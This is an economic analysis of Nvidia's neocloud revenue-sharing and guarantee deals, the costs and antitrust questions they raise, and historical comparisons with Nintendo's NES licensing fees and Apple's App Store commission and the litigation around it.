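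The fee matters much more per chip. If $1.00 of the $2.00 base rate goes towards paying off the chip over six years, the chip cost about $52,600. Nvidia's 50 cents an hour over the same six years would come to about $26,300, or half the sale price. This assumes that rents stay at $3.00, but they usually fall as chips age, although 2026 is an exception. If the rent dropped by 20 cents each year, reaching the base rate in the sixth year, Nvidia would collect half as much, about $13,100 per chip.

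Nvidia's share also depends heavily on how costs are defined. If the neocloud wrote off the same $52,600 chip over four years instead of six, its hourly cost would rise by 50 cents, the base rate would be $2.50, and Nvidia's share at a $3.00 rent would be halved. Nvidia points out in its article that customers still rent the A100, which it launched in 2020. Arguing that chips have a long working life helps Nvidia both by making them look like a better investment and by lowering the base rate.

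### A fee on profit instead of revenue

The forum plan would take a percentage of a model provider's revenue even if the provider made no profit, whereas under Nvidia's contract a neocloud owes nothing until it has covered its costs. The difference is largest when rents are low. At a rent of $3.00, a flat commission of one sixth would bring in 50 cents, the same as Nvidia's contract. At $2.20, the flat commission would bring in 37 cents and leave the neocloud 17 cents short of its costs, while Nvidia's contract would bring in 10 cents and leave the neocloud 10 cents ahead.

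It also gives the neocloud less reason to raise its prices than a flat commission on all revenue would. A flat commission raises the cost of each rental, and the neocloud would pass some of that on to customers. If the base rate matches the neocloud's true costs, the neocloud keeps half of its profit at any price, so its most profitable price is the same as before the deal. In practice the base rate won't match costs exactly, and some pass-through is likely, but much less than with a flat commission.

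A profit share would bring in less than a commission. Half of Anthropic's adjusted operating income in the third quarter of 2026 would have been $1.25 billion, compared with about $2.5 billion from a 15 per cent commission. Without the adjustments, Anthropic made an operating loss, so a profit share would have brought in nothing. The parties would also need to agree on how to define a model provider's costs, which is harder than agreeing on the cost of a rented chip because most of the provider's spending is on research for future models.

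However, the cloud fee, like a charge for blocks of computation, covers work that a share of model sales misses. Kress said in November that the price of tokens, the units in which AI services measure use, had fallen nearly 60 per cent since May, while rents for chips rose. Over that period, a share of rent would have brought in more per hour rented, but a share of token sales would have needed much more use to bring in the same amount.

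### When rents fall or chips stand empty

At a rent equal to the base rate, the neocloud breaks even and Nvidia gets no commission. If the rent falls further, the neocloud can use Nvidia's guarantee. The rate that Nvidia pays for unused capacity isn't public, but if it equals the assumed $2.00 base, 40,000 unused chips would cost Nvidia about $701 million a year, as much as it would earn from four years of commission at a $3.00 rent. At those rates, the commission would cover the cost of the unused chips only if customers rented at least 80 per cent of the capacity. With a $3.00 base and a $6.00 rent, they would need to rent at least two thirds.

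Suppose rents are equally likely to be $3.00 or $1.00 an hour next year. At $3.00, Nvidia earns 50 cents an hour. At $1.00, the neocloud hands its capacity to Nvidia for $2.00, and Nvidia can either rent it out again for only $1.00 or use it for research that it could have done on chips rented elsewhere for $1.00. Either way it loses $1.00 an hour, so on average the contract costs it 25 cents an hour. Rents of $3.00 would have to be twice as likely as rents of $1.00 for the commission to cover the cost of the guarantee.

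The hardware sale can make up for this. At a gross margin of 75 per cent, the assumed $52,600 chip earns Nvidia about $39,400, which is more than the commission over all six years at a constant $3.00 rent. If the neocloud could not have bought the chip without the guarantee, Nvidia could pay for more than two years of empty capacity before it lost money. If another buyer would have taken the chip, the sale isn't a gain from the deal, and only the commission offsets the cost of the guarantee.

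In 2026 the second case looks closer to the truth. IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027* reports Kress as saying on 17 November that demand still exceeded supply, so selling a chip to Sharon AI probably meant that another customer had to wait. Nvidia therefore likely cared at least as much about who bought its chips as about the extra sales. Revenue from its customers outside the hyperscalers rose 195 per cent in a year to $47.5 billion in the October quarter, while data-centre revenue as a whole rose 110 per cent. Daniel Newman, chief executive of the research firm Futurum, argues in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’* that neoclouds are Nvidia's biggest bet on large cloud customers that won't design their own chips. On this view the guarantee is partly a payment to keep loyal buyers in business, and the commission helps to cover it.

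### Approved customers only

According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, Nvidia also told some neoclouds that they could rent the chips only to customers it had approved. It indicated that it would rather they lease the capacity to several smaller AI companies than to one large customer. Some neoclouds resisted, arguing that they should be free to choose their own customers.

A guarantor has ordinary reasons to prefer several small tenants. If a data centre's only tenant fails, Nvidia has to rent the whole site, but if one of ten small tenants fails, only a tenth of the capacity is left empty. Banks often put similar conditions in loans for office buildings. US export rules may also explain some of the vetting of customers, but not a preference for small tenants.

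The preference for several small tenants also fits Nvidia's interest in having many customers. In its July filing, Nvidia attributes part of the growth in its sales outside the hyperscalers to hyperscalers renting from neoclouds. A neocloud that leases everything to Microsoft adds little to the variety of Nvidia's buyers. Lenders would usually prefer Microsoft because it is the safer tenant, so the preference for small tenants suggests that Nvidia was considering more than its own risk as guarantor.

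Some Nvidia employees told current and potential customers that the programme could draw the attention of antitrust authorities, and that how far Nvidia could dictate its customers' business was a sensitive issue. Since 1977, American courts have mostly judged a supplier's limits on resale by weighing the harm to competition against the business reasons for them. Protecting a guarantee is a decent business reason. But Nvidia supplies over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and in July it had $99 billion of equity investments, many of them in companies that build or use AI. A right to choose who gets scarce chips could therefore let it favour companies that it partly owns. The reports contain no evidence that it did this, but the concern would arise even if it never intended to.

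These approvals were a contract term that covered the tenant, not the model, and nothing in the chip would have enforced them. They still gave Nvidia some of the power that a gatekeeper would have under a hardware licensing regime, since it could deny an AI company access to the supported capacity. The companies that resisted needed Nvidia's help to borrow, so one would expect them to be among the least able to refuse.

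### The reported pause and the latest figures

On 27 August the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had paused some of the deals the week before, less than two months after announcing the programme. Its sources did not know the precise reason, but said Nvidia might revise the programme or merge it into another. Kress had praised the programme on an earnings call on 26 August, after the reported pause, telling investors that "we get paid twice", once for the hardware and again through the share of rent.

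Nvidia replied that the new business model was "still in place" and continued to evolve because of high demand. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* treats this as a denial, but notes that the original report said only that Nvidia had put some deals on hold, not that it had abandoned the programme. Nvidia's reply and the original report can therefore both be true, though Nvidia did not address customer approvals. Because the original report relies on unnamed people, the details of the dispute are less certain than the $36 billion, which comes from Nvidia's own filing.

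The timing also gave Nvidia reason to be more cautious. The Indian Express reports that investors fear circular deals, in which Nvidia puts money into companies that then buy its chips, making demand look stronger than it is. In the same month, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a data centre in Ohio that OpenAI plans to use. The $36 billion is much smaller, but Nvidia would have to pay some of it if demand proved as weak as investors fear.

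The programme seems to have continued without growing. In October, EconoTimes' *Nvidia's Neocloud Deals Link Capacity Purchases to Revenue Sharing* (2026) still described agreements that combine a purchase of capacity with a share of revenue above a threshold. In November, Nvidia put its neocloud commitments at $32 billion, down from $36 billion. The fall could be favourable for Nvidia, since commitments shrink when other customers take the capacity. IT Masters Mag explains that they can also shrink or disappear if a neocloud fails to find financing or to install the equipment in time. The total doesn't separate these causes, but it implies that any new deals after July were smaller than the reductions.

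Kress said in November that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective" in its support, and that it was reviewing future guarantees as other sources of capital became available. She was then interim chief executive because Jensen Huang, who had led Nvidia when it launched the programme, had resigned. The board reinstated him 11 days after announcing his resignation. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A 'Good Day' For Neoclouds* reports that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, three of the larger neoclouds, each rose 20 per cent or more that day. Investors evidently expected him to offer neoclouds more generous financial support, though the rise is little evidence of whether he would insist on a commission in return.

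### What Nvidia had to give

The deals confirm part of what the forum writers expected. Without a law to prompt it, Nvidia wanted both a commission and a say in who could use its chips. But it could not simply add the fee to its existing terms. Under the single-monopoly-profit argument, a seller must cut its price to make room for a commission. Nvidia instead kept its normal price and gave credit support, a concession that may turn out to be more expensive than a price cut.

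The exchange isn't very attractive to a neocloud that can already borrow. Suppose the guarantee reduces its interest rate by four percentage points. If its debt on the assumed $52,600 chip averages half the purchase price over six years, it saves about $1,050 a year, or 12 cents an hour, but pays Nvidia 50 cents an hour when the rent is $3.00. A neocloud would accept only if it were worried about empty capacity or could not get the loan without the guarantee. The companies most willing to pay the commission are therefore likely to be those with the weakest prospects, which makes guaranteeing them riskier for Nvidia than guaranteeing an average neocloud.

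The commission can spread only so far, because neoclouds accept it to get Nvidia's guarantee, which helps them borrow. In August Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with several large investors to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, mostly at the investors' own risk. If that money arrives, more neoclouds will be able to borrow without giving up half of their profit. The hyperscalers, which account for more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, never needed the guarantee, and Nvidia said in its filing that it expects them to keep securing their own sites and power. Nvidia can collect a voluntary commission of this kind from them only indirectly, through what they rent from neoclouds.

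In the Ohio deal, Nvidia instead gave its guarantees in exchange for the site hosting only its AI hardware, with limited exceptions. The guarantees end if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating. The terms in the filing include no share of OpenAI's revenue. Nvidia used its largest guarantee to secure 20 years of chip demand, which at its margins is probably worth far more than a commission.

A licensing law would change the bargaining, because a neocloud or a hyperscaler could not avoid the gatekeeper by finding a cheaper loan. Nvidia might then get a fee without guaranteeing anything. The antitrust worry about approvals would also be weaker if a statute required them, though a law that obliged Nvidia to vet users would not necessarily entitle it to charge for doing so. But Nvidia would have to bargain with the customers that need it least, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which can offer their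 own chips. The neoclouds' objections were only about some of their customers, and they were getting billions of dollars of support.

Nvidia says in its filing that demand for open-source models promotes the use of its products, and that regulations limiting its ability to support other companies' models and applications could materially affect its business. Companies list many unlikely risks in such filings, so on its own this is weak evidence of how Nvidia views rules about models. It does fit the deals, in which Nvidia wanted to choose among paying customers but showed no interest in restricting what they ran.

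## Nintendo's lockout chip and the fees game makers paid

Nvidia's cloud contracts did not limit which models a neocloud's tenants could run. By contrast, the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), a games console launched in the United States in 1985, ran only games that Nintendo had approved, and Nintendo took a fee on every copy. No law required this, but it is the closest historical example of hardware licensing with a commission. Court records and histories preserve most of the terms.

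### How the console checked a cartridge

NES games came on cartridges, plastic cases that held the game in a memory chip. Nintendo put a small extra processor in the console and a matching one in each cartridge, both running a program called 10NES. Judge Rader (1992), in *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc.*, describes the console's processor as a lock and the cartridge's as a key. When a player inserted a cartridge, the two processors exchanged a timed sequence of signals. Lunney (1989), in *Atari Games v. Nintendo*, explains that the game stopped if the signals ended or failed to match.

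The lock checked the cartridge for a key but did not check the game itself. This worked because Nintendo made every authorised cartridge and put the key only in games it had approved. An AI model has no cartridge, so an AI chip would have to check the model itself. The lock also depended on the 10NES program staying secret, because anyone who worked it out could make keys. The signatures proposed for AI chips do not have this weakness.

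Atari's VCS, the leading console before the NES, had no lock. The Digital Antiquarian's *Generation Nintendo* (2016) recounts how Activision, and then hundreds of other companies, sold games for it without paying Atari anything. Nvidia is in a similar position today, since companies can sell AI models that run on its chips without paying it a commission. The Japanese version of Nintendo's console, which sold more than 2.5 million units in its first 18 months, also had no lock. Nintendo introduced the lock with the American model and did not make Japanese owners replace their consoles, so the case offers no precedent for replacement sales.

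Nintendo justified the lockout chip as quality control. American sales of home video games had fallen from $3 billion in 1983 to $100 million in 1985, and the company blamed a flood of poor cartridges. Lunney thought players had more likely grown bored with weak machines, which would make the quality argument less convincing.

### What game makers paid

Nintendo charged outside game companies a royalty of 20 per cent of sales, according to *PONG*, a chapter of the book *Invisible Engines*. NintendoSoup's *Here's How Much Nintendo Made Per NES Cartridge Sold To Third-Party Publishers* gives a breakdown from Yoshiki Okamoto, a former producer at the Japanese publisher Capcom. When a game sold for 10,000 yen, he said, the shop kept 3,000, the publisher 4,000 and Nintendo 3,000, half of which went to the contractors that made the cartridge. The 1,500 yen Nintendo kept was 15 per cent of the retail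 price, or 21 per cent of the 7,000 yen the shop paid, so the two accounts agree fairly well. Both put the fee within the 15–30 per cent that the 2025 forum plan proposed for AI models.

Publishers paid before production started, often with bank loans, and Nintendo did not take back unsold copies. Because publishers paid the fee on every copy made, including unsold ones, it was a larger share of revenue for a game that sold poorly than for a hit. The table uses Okamoto's figures and assumes that the publisher bore the whole loss on unsold copies.

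| Copies sold | Publisher's revenue per copy made | Left after paying Nintendo | Nintendo's net fee as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | ¥7,000 | ¥4,000 | 21% |
| 80% | ¥5,600 | ¥2,600 | 27% |
| 60% | ¥4,200 | ¥1,200 | 36% |
| 40% | ¥2,800 | −¥200 | 54% |

The publisher still had to pay to develop and advertise the game out of what was left. Nvidia's revenue share has the opposite effect, taking the least when business is bad.

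The Digital Antiquarian reports that cartridge sales reached $1.5 billion in 1989. A 20 per cent royalty on all of them would have been $300 million, but actual royalties were lower because Nintendo published many of the most popular games itself and earned the full profit on those.

### Limits on titles, copies and rival consoles

According to Rader's opinion, Nintendo limited each licensee to five new games a year and barred it from licensing those games for other consoles for two years. A few successful publishers, including Acclaim and Konami, later got permission for five more. Lunney writes that Nintendo admitted in court filings that its standard licence let it decide how many copies of each game a licensee could sell.

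Nintendo's control over the number of copies caused the most anger. Atari Games, an arcade game maker, said it could get only "a small fraction" of the cartridges it wanted and had lost $30–35 million as a result, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Atari Games Sues Nintendo for $100 Million* (1988). Other publishers believed that Nintendo gave them fewer cartridges if they also made games for its competitor Sega. These companies all wanted more cartridges, so their account of Nintendo's motives needs some caution, but the licence did give Nintendo the power they complained about.

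Game makers accepted Nintendo's terms because they had few other places to sell console games. Lunney cites an estimate that Nintendo had 74 per cent of a $2.3 billion American market in 1988. *PONG* puts Nintendo's share at 90 per cent in 1987. A similar exclusivity clause for AI would keep an approved model off Google's TPUs for two years. Because Nvidia has a 75 per cent margin on its chips, it would probably gain more from that clause than from a commission.

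### The lock in court

Atari Games had been trying to break the lock since 1986. Its engineers monitored the signals, then dissolved layers of the chips with chemicals to read the program under a microscope, but neither method worked. The company took a licence in December 1987. A few weeks later its lawyer got a copy of the program from the US Copyright Office by falsely stating that Atari Games was a defendant in a lawsuit over it. The engineers used the copy to write a program that produced the same signals. In December 1988 Atari Games began selling unlicensed cartridges through its subsidiary Tengen and sued Nintendo for monopolising the market.

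A judge first barred Nintendo from suing shops that sold the unlicensed games. An appeals court cancelled that order in 1990. Norgle (1990), in *Atari Games Corporation v. Nintendo of America Inc*, found too little evidence to support the order and added that many of the licence restrictions, including limits on the number of cartridges, were not automatically illegal. In March 1991 a court ordered Atari Games to stop selling its cartridges and recall those already in shops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nintendo Wins Court Order Halting Rivals*.

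Rader's court upheld the 1991 order because it found that Atari Games had probably infringed Nintendo's copyright. But the judges accepted that copyright protected only the particular program Nintendo had written, not the general idea of unlocking a console with a stream of data.

Sega's Genesis console used a much simpler check, which searched each game for the letters S-E-G-A and then displayed a message that Sega had produced or licensed it. Accolade, a game company without a licence, copied the code of Sega's games to learn how to make its own compatible. In August 1992 a federal appeals court allowed Accolade to sell its games. The Los Angeles Times' *Ruling Lets Sega Rival Copy Codes* calls this the first binding appeals ruling on how copyright applies to reverse engineering, or taking a product apart to see how it works. Together, the two cases left a legal route for a company that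 worked out a lock by studying products it had obtained honestly.

Anyone who objected to an AI chip licence probably could not take that route, because reverse engineering would not reveal the secret signing key and a licensing law would presumably prohibit bypassing the check. Nvidia would therefore have a stronger lock than Nintendo or Sega had, which makes the record of antitrust law more important.

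American antitrust law did little about Nintendo's fees. Atari Corp., a separate company from Atari Games, sued Nintendo for $160 million over the licences. According to UPI's *Nintendo wins antitrust suit* (1992), the jury found that Nintendo had monopoly power but had not intended to monopolise the market, and that its licensing had caused Atari no damages. The jurors could not agree whether the licence was an unreasonable restraint of trade.

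In 1991 Nintendo settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 39 states that it had forced shops to sell the console for at least $99.99. The settlement did not cover the terms for game makers. Nintendo paid the states $4.75 million and offered customers up to $25 million in $5 coupons, according to MuckRock's *The People Versus Mario*. Customers could spend the coupons only on NES games, so the coupons encouraged purchases that earned Nintendo money. The FTC dropped a separate monopoly investigation in 1992.

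### Regulators and competitors loosen the terms

According to *PONG*, the FTC's scrutiny persuaded Nintendo to drop the two-year exclusivity rule and let licensees make their own cartridges. Nintendo kept the lockout chip and the royalty. Letting licensees make cartridges seems to have changed little, since none had taken up the offer when the Los Angeles Times' *Nintendo to Ease Manufacturing Rules* (1990) appeared. Under a licence for the later Nintendo 64 console, published by FindLaw, publishers still bought their finished games from Nintendo.

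Competition took longer to have an effect. Sega launched the Genesis in the United States in 1989 but had no more than 10–15 per cent of the market through 1991, according to a history that MuckRock quotes. By 1994 Sega was outselling Nintendo in the most important part of the market. The Los Angeles Times' *Jury Orders Nintendo to Pay $208.3 Million in Patent Case* (1994) says that Nintendo's high licence fees helped drive developers to Sega. But *PONG* describes Sega's royalties as virtually identical, so fees alone can't explain the shift. Nintendo's limits on titles and copies may have mattered more.

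Losing ground to Sega also changed what Nintendo was willing to approve. Nintendo had kept sex and violence out of its games and mocked Sega when Congress held hearings about such content. In 1994, with its profit falling, it began to allow more violence. This is a bad sign for any plan that relies on a chip maker to enforce safety standards, because a company that earns money from approvals has a reason to relax its standards when a competitor is gaining.

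Sony then offered publishers a better deal with the PlayStation, which used compact discs and went on sale in Japan in 1994. In an example from Okamoto, quoted by GamesRadar+, Capcom paid Sony 1,800 yen per disc, of which 200 yen covered manufacturing and 1,600 yen was Sony's share. Sony refunded its share on unsold copies. Sony's share was slightly higher than Nintendo's 1,500 yen, but the publisher paid 1,200 yen less in total and took much less risk. Several leading publishers, including Capcom and Konami, moved to Sony. This suggests that publishers will accept a large fee if the other terms suit them.

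European regulators went further than American ones. Nintendo and Sega together had 90 per cent of the British market, according to The Seattle Times' *Britain Says Nintendo, Sega Guilty Of Monopoly Practices* (1995). The UK's Monopolies and Mergers Commission found that they kept console prices low while inflating game prices. It wanted them to drop some licence restrictions and raised the possibility of price controls if they refused, Tech Monitor reports. Nintendo denied that its prices were excessive.

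The European Commission formally objected to the console makers' licences in 1996, and Sega, Nintendo and Sony all changed them, according to the law firm CMS's *Commission opens proceedings against Nintendo’s distribution practices*. GameSpot's *European Commission Targets Sega* reports that Sega removed its limit on the number of games and stopped requiring approval for games that did not carry its trademark. Sony gave up its right to manufacture every game. Competition had already weakened Nintendo's position by then, so regulators probably did more to end the formal limits in Europe than to get publishers better deals. Royalties continued, and publishers were still paying Sony $3 to $9 per disc on the PlayStation 2, which launched in 2000.

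### Cheap consoles, expensive games

Hiroshi Yamauchi, Nintendo's president, told his staff to give up large profits on the console because it was "really just a tool to sell software". Nintendo launched the NES in the United States at $249 and made an operating loss on it. Sony later priced the PlayStation 2 at $299 when outside estimates put its manufacturing cost at over $400. Falling component costs gave it a positive gross margin by 2004, but Sony's own games and royalties still brought in 60–70 per cent of PlayStation profits.

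The approach works because players spend so much on games. Nintendo sold 7 million consoles and 33 million cartridges in the United States in 1988. At about $100 per console and $30 per cartridge, that is $700 million of hardware and $1 billion of games. The $1.7 billion total matches Lunney's market estimate, 74 per cent of $2.3 billion.

Lunney uses invented figures to show why Nintendo might prefer to earn its profit on games. Suppose a console costs $100 to make and Nintendo could sell 8 million at that price. If anyone could make cartridges, Nintendo would do best by charging $300 for the console and selling 4 million, for a profit of $800 million. If it sold the console at cost and took a $20 margin on each cartridge, it could make up to $1.52 billion. Enthusiasts would buy many cartridges and pay a lot in total, while casual players could still afford a console. Nintendo would earn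 the full $1.52 billion only if the number of cartridges each customer bought exactly matched how much they valued the system. With no such link, it would still earn $800 million.

In this example, a customer who values the system at $200 more than it costs to supply would buy ten cartridges, and Nintendo would collect the whole $200 through its margins on them. If Nintendo also added $50 to the price of the console, the customer would not buy the console. Real customers are less predictable, so a console maker can usually earn something on both products, but a higher margin on one leaves less to collect on the other.

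A company called 3DO tried the reverse in 1993. It charged game developers about a fifth of the usual royalty and let electronics companies make the console, which they sold for $700 when competing consoles cost $150–200. Few people bought the console, few developers wrote games for it, and 3DO stopped selling console technology in 1996.

### Adding a fee to a 75 per cent margin

Nvidia's chips are expensive, as 3DO's console was, but Nvidia's customers are businesses that expect to earn money from the chips. If Nvidia copied Nintendo and sold chips at cost, it would give up about $80 billion a quarter in data-centre gross profit. Even a 100 per cent commission on Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue would replace only a third of that. Nintendo could make its money from games because its customers spent more on them than on consoles.

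A lower price would also achieve less for Nvidia than for a console maker. As Lunney points out, a cheap console lets people who are unsure about video games try them before paying much. Hyperscalers don't need that inducement, and Nvidia couldn't supply many more chips if they wanted them, so a discount would mostly benefit existing buyers.

Nvidia would therefore have little reason to cut its chip price voluntarily. If it added a commission without lowering the price, its largest customers could also avoid the commission more easily than Nintendo's could. Google, for example, already has its own AI chips, called TPUs. Game publishers rarely had the money or skill to build a successful console, though Trip Hawkins left Electronic Arts, the publisher he founded, to try with 3DO.

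Nintendo's customers got a cheap console first and paid for it gradually through their games. If a law let Nvidia charge a commission on chips it had already sold, the owners would pay a similar fee without having received a discount on the hardware.

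## Apple's App Store commission

The 2025 forum plan took its 15–30 per cent rate from Apple's App Store. The store is technically closer to a chip licence than Nintendo's lock was, because Apple approves software that other companies write for a general-purpose device, which checks a digital signature before running it, whereas Nintendo manufactured the cartridges it approved. Since the store opened in 2008, lawsuits have revealed how much Apple earns from its commission, and courts and regulators in several countries have begun to limit it.

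### How Apple collects the money

Apple combines three controls. An iPhone opens only apps that carry a signature Apple has authorised. Apple lets an app into its store only after reviewing it against published guidelines. A developer that sells digital goods in an app has normally had to use Apple's payment system, in which Apple takes the customer's money, keeps a commission and sends the developer the rest. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (2021) describes standard terms under which Apple kept 30 per cent.

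The controls depend on one another. If iPhones ran unsigned apps, developers could sell their apps outside the App Store. Without app review, a developer could hide its own card form in an app. If customers paid developers directly, Apple would have to ask developers what they had earned.

An AI chip could include a similar signature check, but it couldn't track customers' payments. The chipmaker would have to calculate its percentage commission from the model provider's accounts, and would need the right to audit them. Expiring licences would help it collect, because it could refuse to renew the licence of a provider that had not paid.

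Most apps pay Apple no commission. About 80 per cent are free, and Apple charges commission only on digital goods and services, so apps owe nothing on income from taxi rides, shoes or advertising. Games accounted for about 70 per cent of App Store revenue, which came from less than 10 per cent of the store's customers. In the third quarter of 2017, fewer than one in 200 Apple accounts spent more than $450, and those accounts produced 53.7 per cent of all billings. Nearly all commission on AI models would likewise come from a few providers.

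Apple's commission is 15 per cent for small developers and for subscriptions after their first year. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, admitted at the trial that he had lawsuits at the back of his mind when it introduced the small-developer rate. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers concluded that only legal action seemed to make Apple reconsider its prices.

Apple rejected Nvidia's game-streaming app, which ran games on remote computers and sent the pictures to the player's phone, along with similar apps from Google and Microsoft. In September 2020 Apple changed its guidelines to allow game streaming, but only if the streaming company submitted every game as a separate app, and none of the three did. A chip gatekeeper would likewise have to choose whether to approve a cloud service that offers many AI models through one account as a whole or model by model. Approving each model separately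 would give the gatekeeper much more to charge for and much more power to cause delays.

### What the commission earned

The best evidence on profit comes from the lawsuit that Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, brought against Apple in 2020. Epic's financial expert, Ned Barnes, first estimated that the App Store had an operating margin of 79.6 per cent in both 2018 and 2019. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after all running costs, including staff and research, which makes it a stricter measure than the gross margin used for Nvidia. After seeing documents from Cook's files, Barnes revised his estimate to over 75 per cent for both years.

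Apple replied that it did not keep profit accounts for separate divisions and that Barnes's analysis was inaccurate. The judge disagreed, because Apple's own finance team had tracked the store's revenue, allocated a share of research and corporate overheads to the store, and calculated a margin close to Barnes's. She accepted that there are several ways to divide shared costs, but the estimate is fairly solid because the two sides' calculations were close.

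Barnes was less convincing on whether the margin was unusual. He compared the App Store with online marketplaces such as eBay, with margins of 20–30 per cent, and Alibaba, with margins of 29–50 per cent. The judge thought these were poor comparisons because none of the marketplaces depends on the same kind of digital sales, and he had left out the app stores of Google, Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo. She still called Apple's margin "extraordinarily high" by any normal standard.

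At a 30 per cent commission, a margin of 75 per cent means that Apple spent about 7.5 cents of each dollar that customers paid and kept 22.5 cents as profit. Reviewing apps accounts for only part of the 7.5 cents. Apple's managers did not treat the rate as a measure of cost either. Steve Jobs said at the launch that the 30 per cent was meant to pay for running the store. In 2011 Phil Schiller, a senior executive, asked in an internal email whether Apple could lower the rate to 25 or 20 per cent once the store made $1 billion a year in profit. The judge said the two remarks confirmed that the rate was "not tied to anything in particular".

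The UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal examined the same question in a claim that the academic Rachael Kent brought for about 36 million Apple device users. The tribunal accepted estimates that the store earned a return of about 75 per cent on revenue, 110 per cent on assets and 375 per cent on capital employed, according to Macfarlanes' *Competition Appeal Tribunal makes first damages award under collective proceedings regime*. Hausfeld (2025), the law firm that represented Kent, reports that the tribunal rejected Apple's repeated argument that its products were too closely integrated to measure the store's profit separately.

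In October 2025 the tribunal ruled that Apple's price was excessive and unfair. It relied mainly on three stores that sell games for personal computers, where developers have other ways to reach customers. Epic's store and Microsoft's charge 12 per cent, and Steam, the largest, charges about 20 per cent to its biggest developers. The tribunal estimated from these rates that a competitive commission would have been 17.5 per cent for distributing apps. It settled on 10 per cent for in-app payments, the headline rate of the payment company Paddle. These benchmarks are imperfect, because Epic's store is a challenger with a reason to price low and Paddle's founder was Kent's only factual witness. But even Steam's rate for its biggest developers is a third below Apple's.

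### What courts and regulators have changed

The 2021 American judgment was mostly a win for Apple. The judge found that Apple had over 55 per cent of the market for mobile game transactions, but that Epic had not shown barriers to entry or harm to output, so she did not find an illegal monopoly. She left the 30 per cent commission in place, but ordered Apple under California law to stop preventing developers from telling customers about other ways to pay.

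Apple then allowed links to outside websites but charged 27 per cent on purchases made through them. A developer that also paid about 3 per cent for card processing would have saved nothing, and few added links. In April 2025 the judge found that Apple had wilfully violated her order and barred it from taking any commission on these purchases. PhoneArena's *Epic vs Apple* explains that an appeals court upheld the violation in December but thought the ban on all commission went too far. The court also let Apple stop developers from making their links more prominent than Apple's own buttons.

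The appeals court wanted Apple to be able to charge a reasonable amount and sent the case back to the judge to set it. It paused those proceedings in early April 2026 and restarted them later that month, according to MacRumors' *Epic Games Wins Reversal of Stay in App Store Fee Legal Battle* (2026). The Supreme Court has since taken up the case and will hear it on 11 January 2027. AppleInsider's *Epic wants Apple punished for following letter but not spirit* (2026) presents the dispute as being about whether a company can violate an order while complying with its exact words. Until the courts decide, purchases through outside links in the United States carry no commission, as Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) reported in mid-November.

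In the European Union, a law called the Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to let developers tell customers about offers elsewhere. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting this and said that developers should be able to inform customers free of charge (Avcioglu, 2026, *Apple revamps EU App Store fees to resolve regulatory dispute*). Since 1 October 2026 Apple has charged every developer in the EU under one set of rates (Apple, 2026). The reduced rates below are for small developers and certain other programmes.

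| How the customer gets the app and pays | Standard rate | Reduced rate |
|---|---|---|
| App Store, Apple's payment system | 26% | 15% |
| App Store, another payment system in the app | 20% | 10% |
| App Store, purchase on an outside website | 15% | 10% |
| Another app store or the developer's website | 5% | 5% |

The gaps between the standard rates give a rough price for each service. A developer saves six points by using another payment company, though it must then pay that company. It saves another five by sending customers to a website and ten more by leaving the App Store. The remaining 5 per cent is a charge for Apple's technology. Apple set these rates under pressure from a regulator, so they are not market prices, but they give the clearest separation so far between a fee for access and the fees for a shop and a payment service. An AI chip maker would offer model providers only access.

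Apple's new terms also replaced a fee of 50 cents for each installation above one million with a percentage of sales. The regulators had criticised the installation fee for discouraging developers from using other stores. Under that fee, an app funded by advertising would have owed about €1 million for three million installations, although it sold nothing. A charge for each hour of chip time would likewise be owed whether or not the developer sold anything.

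*Apple changes fees for alternative app stores in EU* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the European Commission welcomed the new terms and would monitor them. *EU welcomes Apple's new App Store terms, Epic calls them junk fees* (KNTS, 2026) reports that the Commission has not closed the case and that Epic says the terms still break the law. Apple's standard rate fell only from 30 to 26 per cent after more than a year of pressure, including the fine.

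*Dr Rachael Kent v Apple Inc. and Apple Distribution International Ltd* (2026), an order the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal made on 27 July, requires Apple to pay damages with 8 per cent simple interest. The two sides still had to submit their calculations, and no money is due until Apple's appeals end. Kent's lawyers had put the total at £1.2 billion, according to ARY News' *Apple refused permission to appeal UK ruling on app store commissions*. In March the Court of Appeal had scheduled a single hearing on whether Apple may appeal and, if so, on the appeal itself, according to Zekaria's *Apple scheduled appeal bid to challenge UK class action ruling* (2026).

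An Australian court went further on app distribution in October 2026, when it ordered Apple to allow rival iPhone app stores from 1 March 2027, according to TechRadar's *Apple just got slapped for 'non-competitive conduct' by Australia’s top court*.

### Who paid the commission

Kent sued on behalf of users, so the tribunal had to decide how much of the excess commission developers had passed on to them through higher prices. It ruled that developers had passed on half. On a £10 in-app purchase at the 30 per cent rate, Apple took £3, and the tribunal thought a competitive charge would have been £1. The user therefore paid £1 too much, and the developer bore the other £1 of the overcharge.

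The 50 per cent pass-on figure is rough. Both sides' experts had tried to measure pass-on statistically, but the tribunal found their results unreliable and reasoned instead from the cost of serving one more customer. A developer with no such cost gains nothing by raising its price, because the price that brings in the most revenue also leaves it with the most after Apple takes a fixed percentage. A music service that pays royalties for every subscriber has good reason to raise its price, and Apple had conceded to the European Commission that music services passed on the fee. The tribunal's range was from almost nothing to about 90 per cent, and Macfarlanes quotes it as choosing 50 per cent by "informed guesswork".

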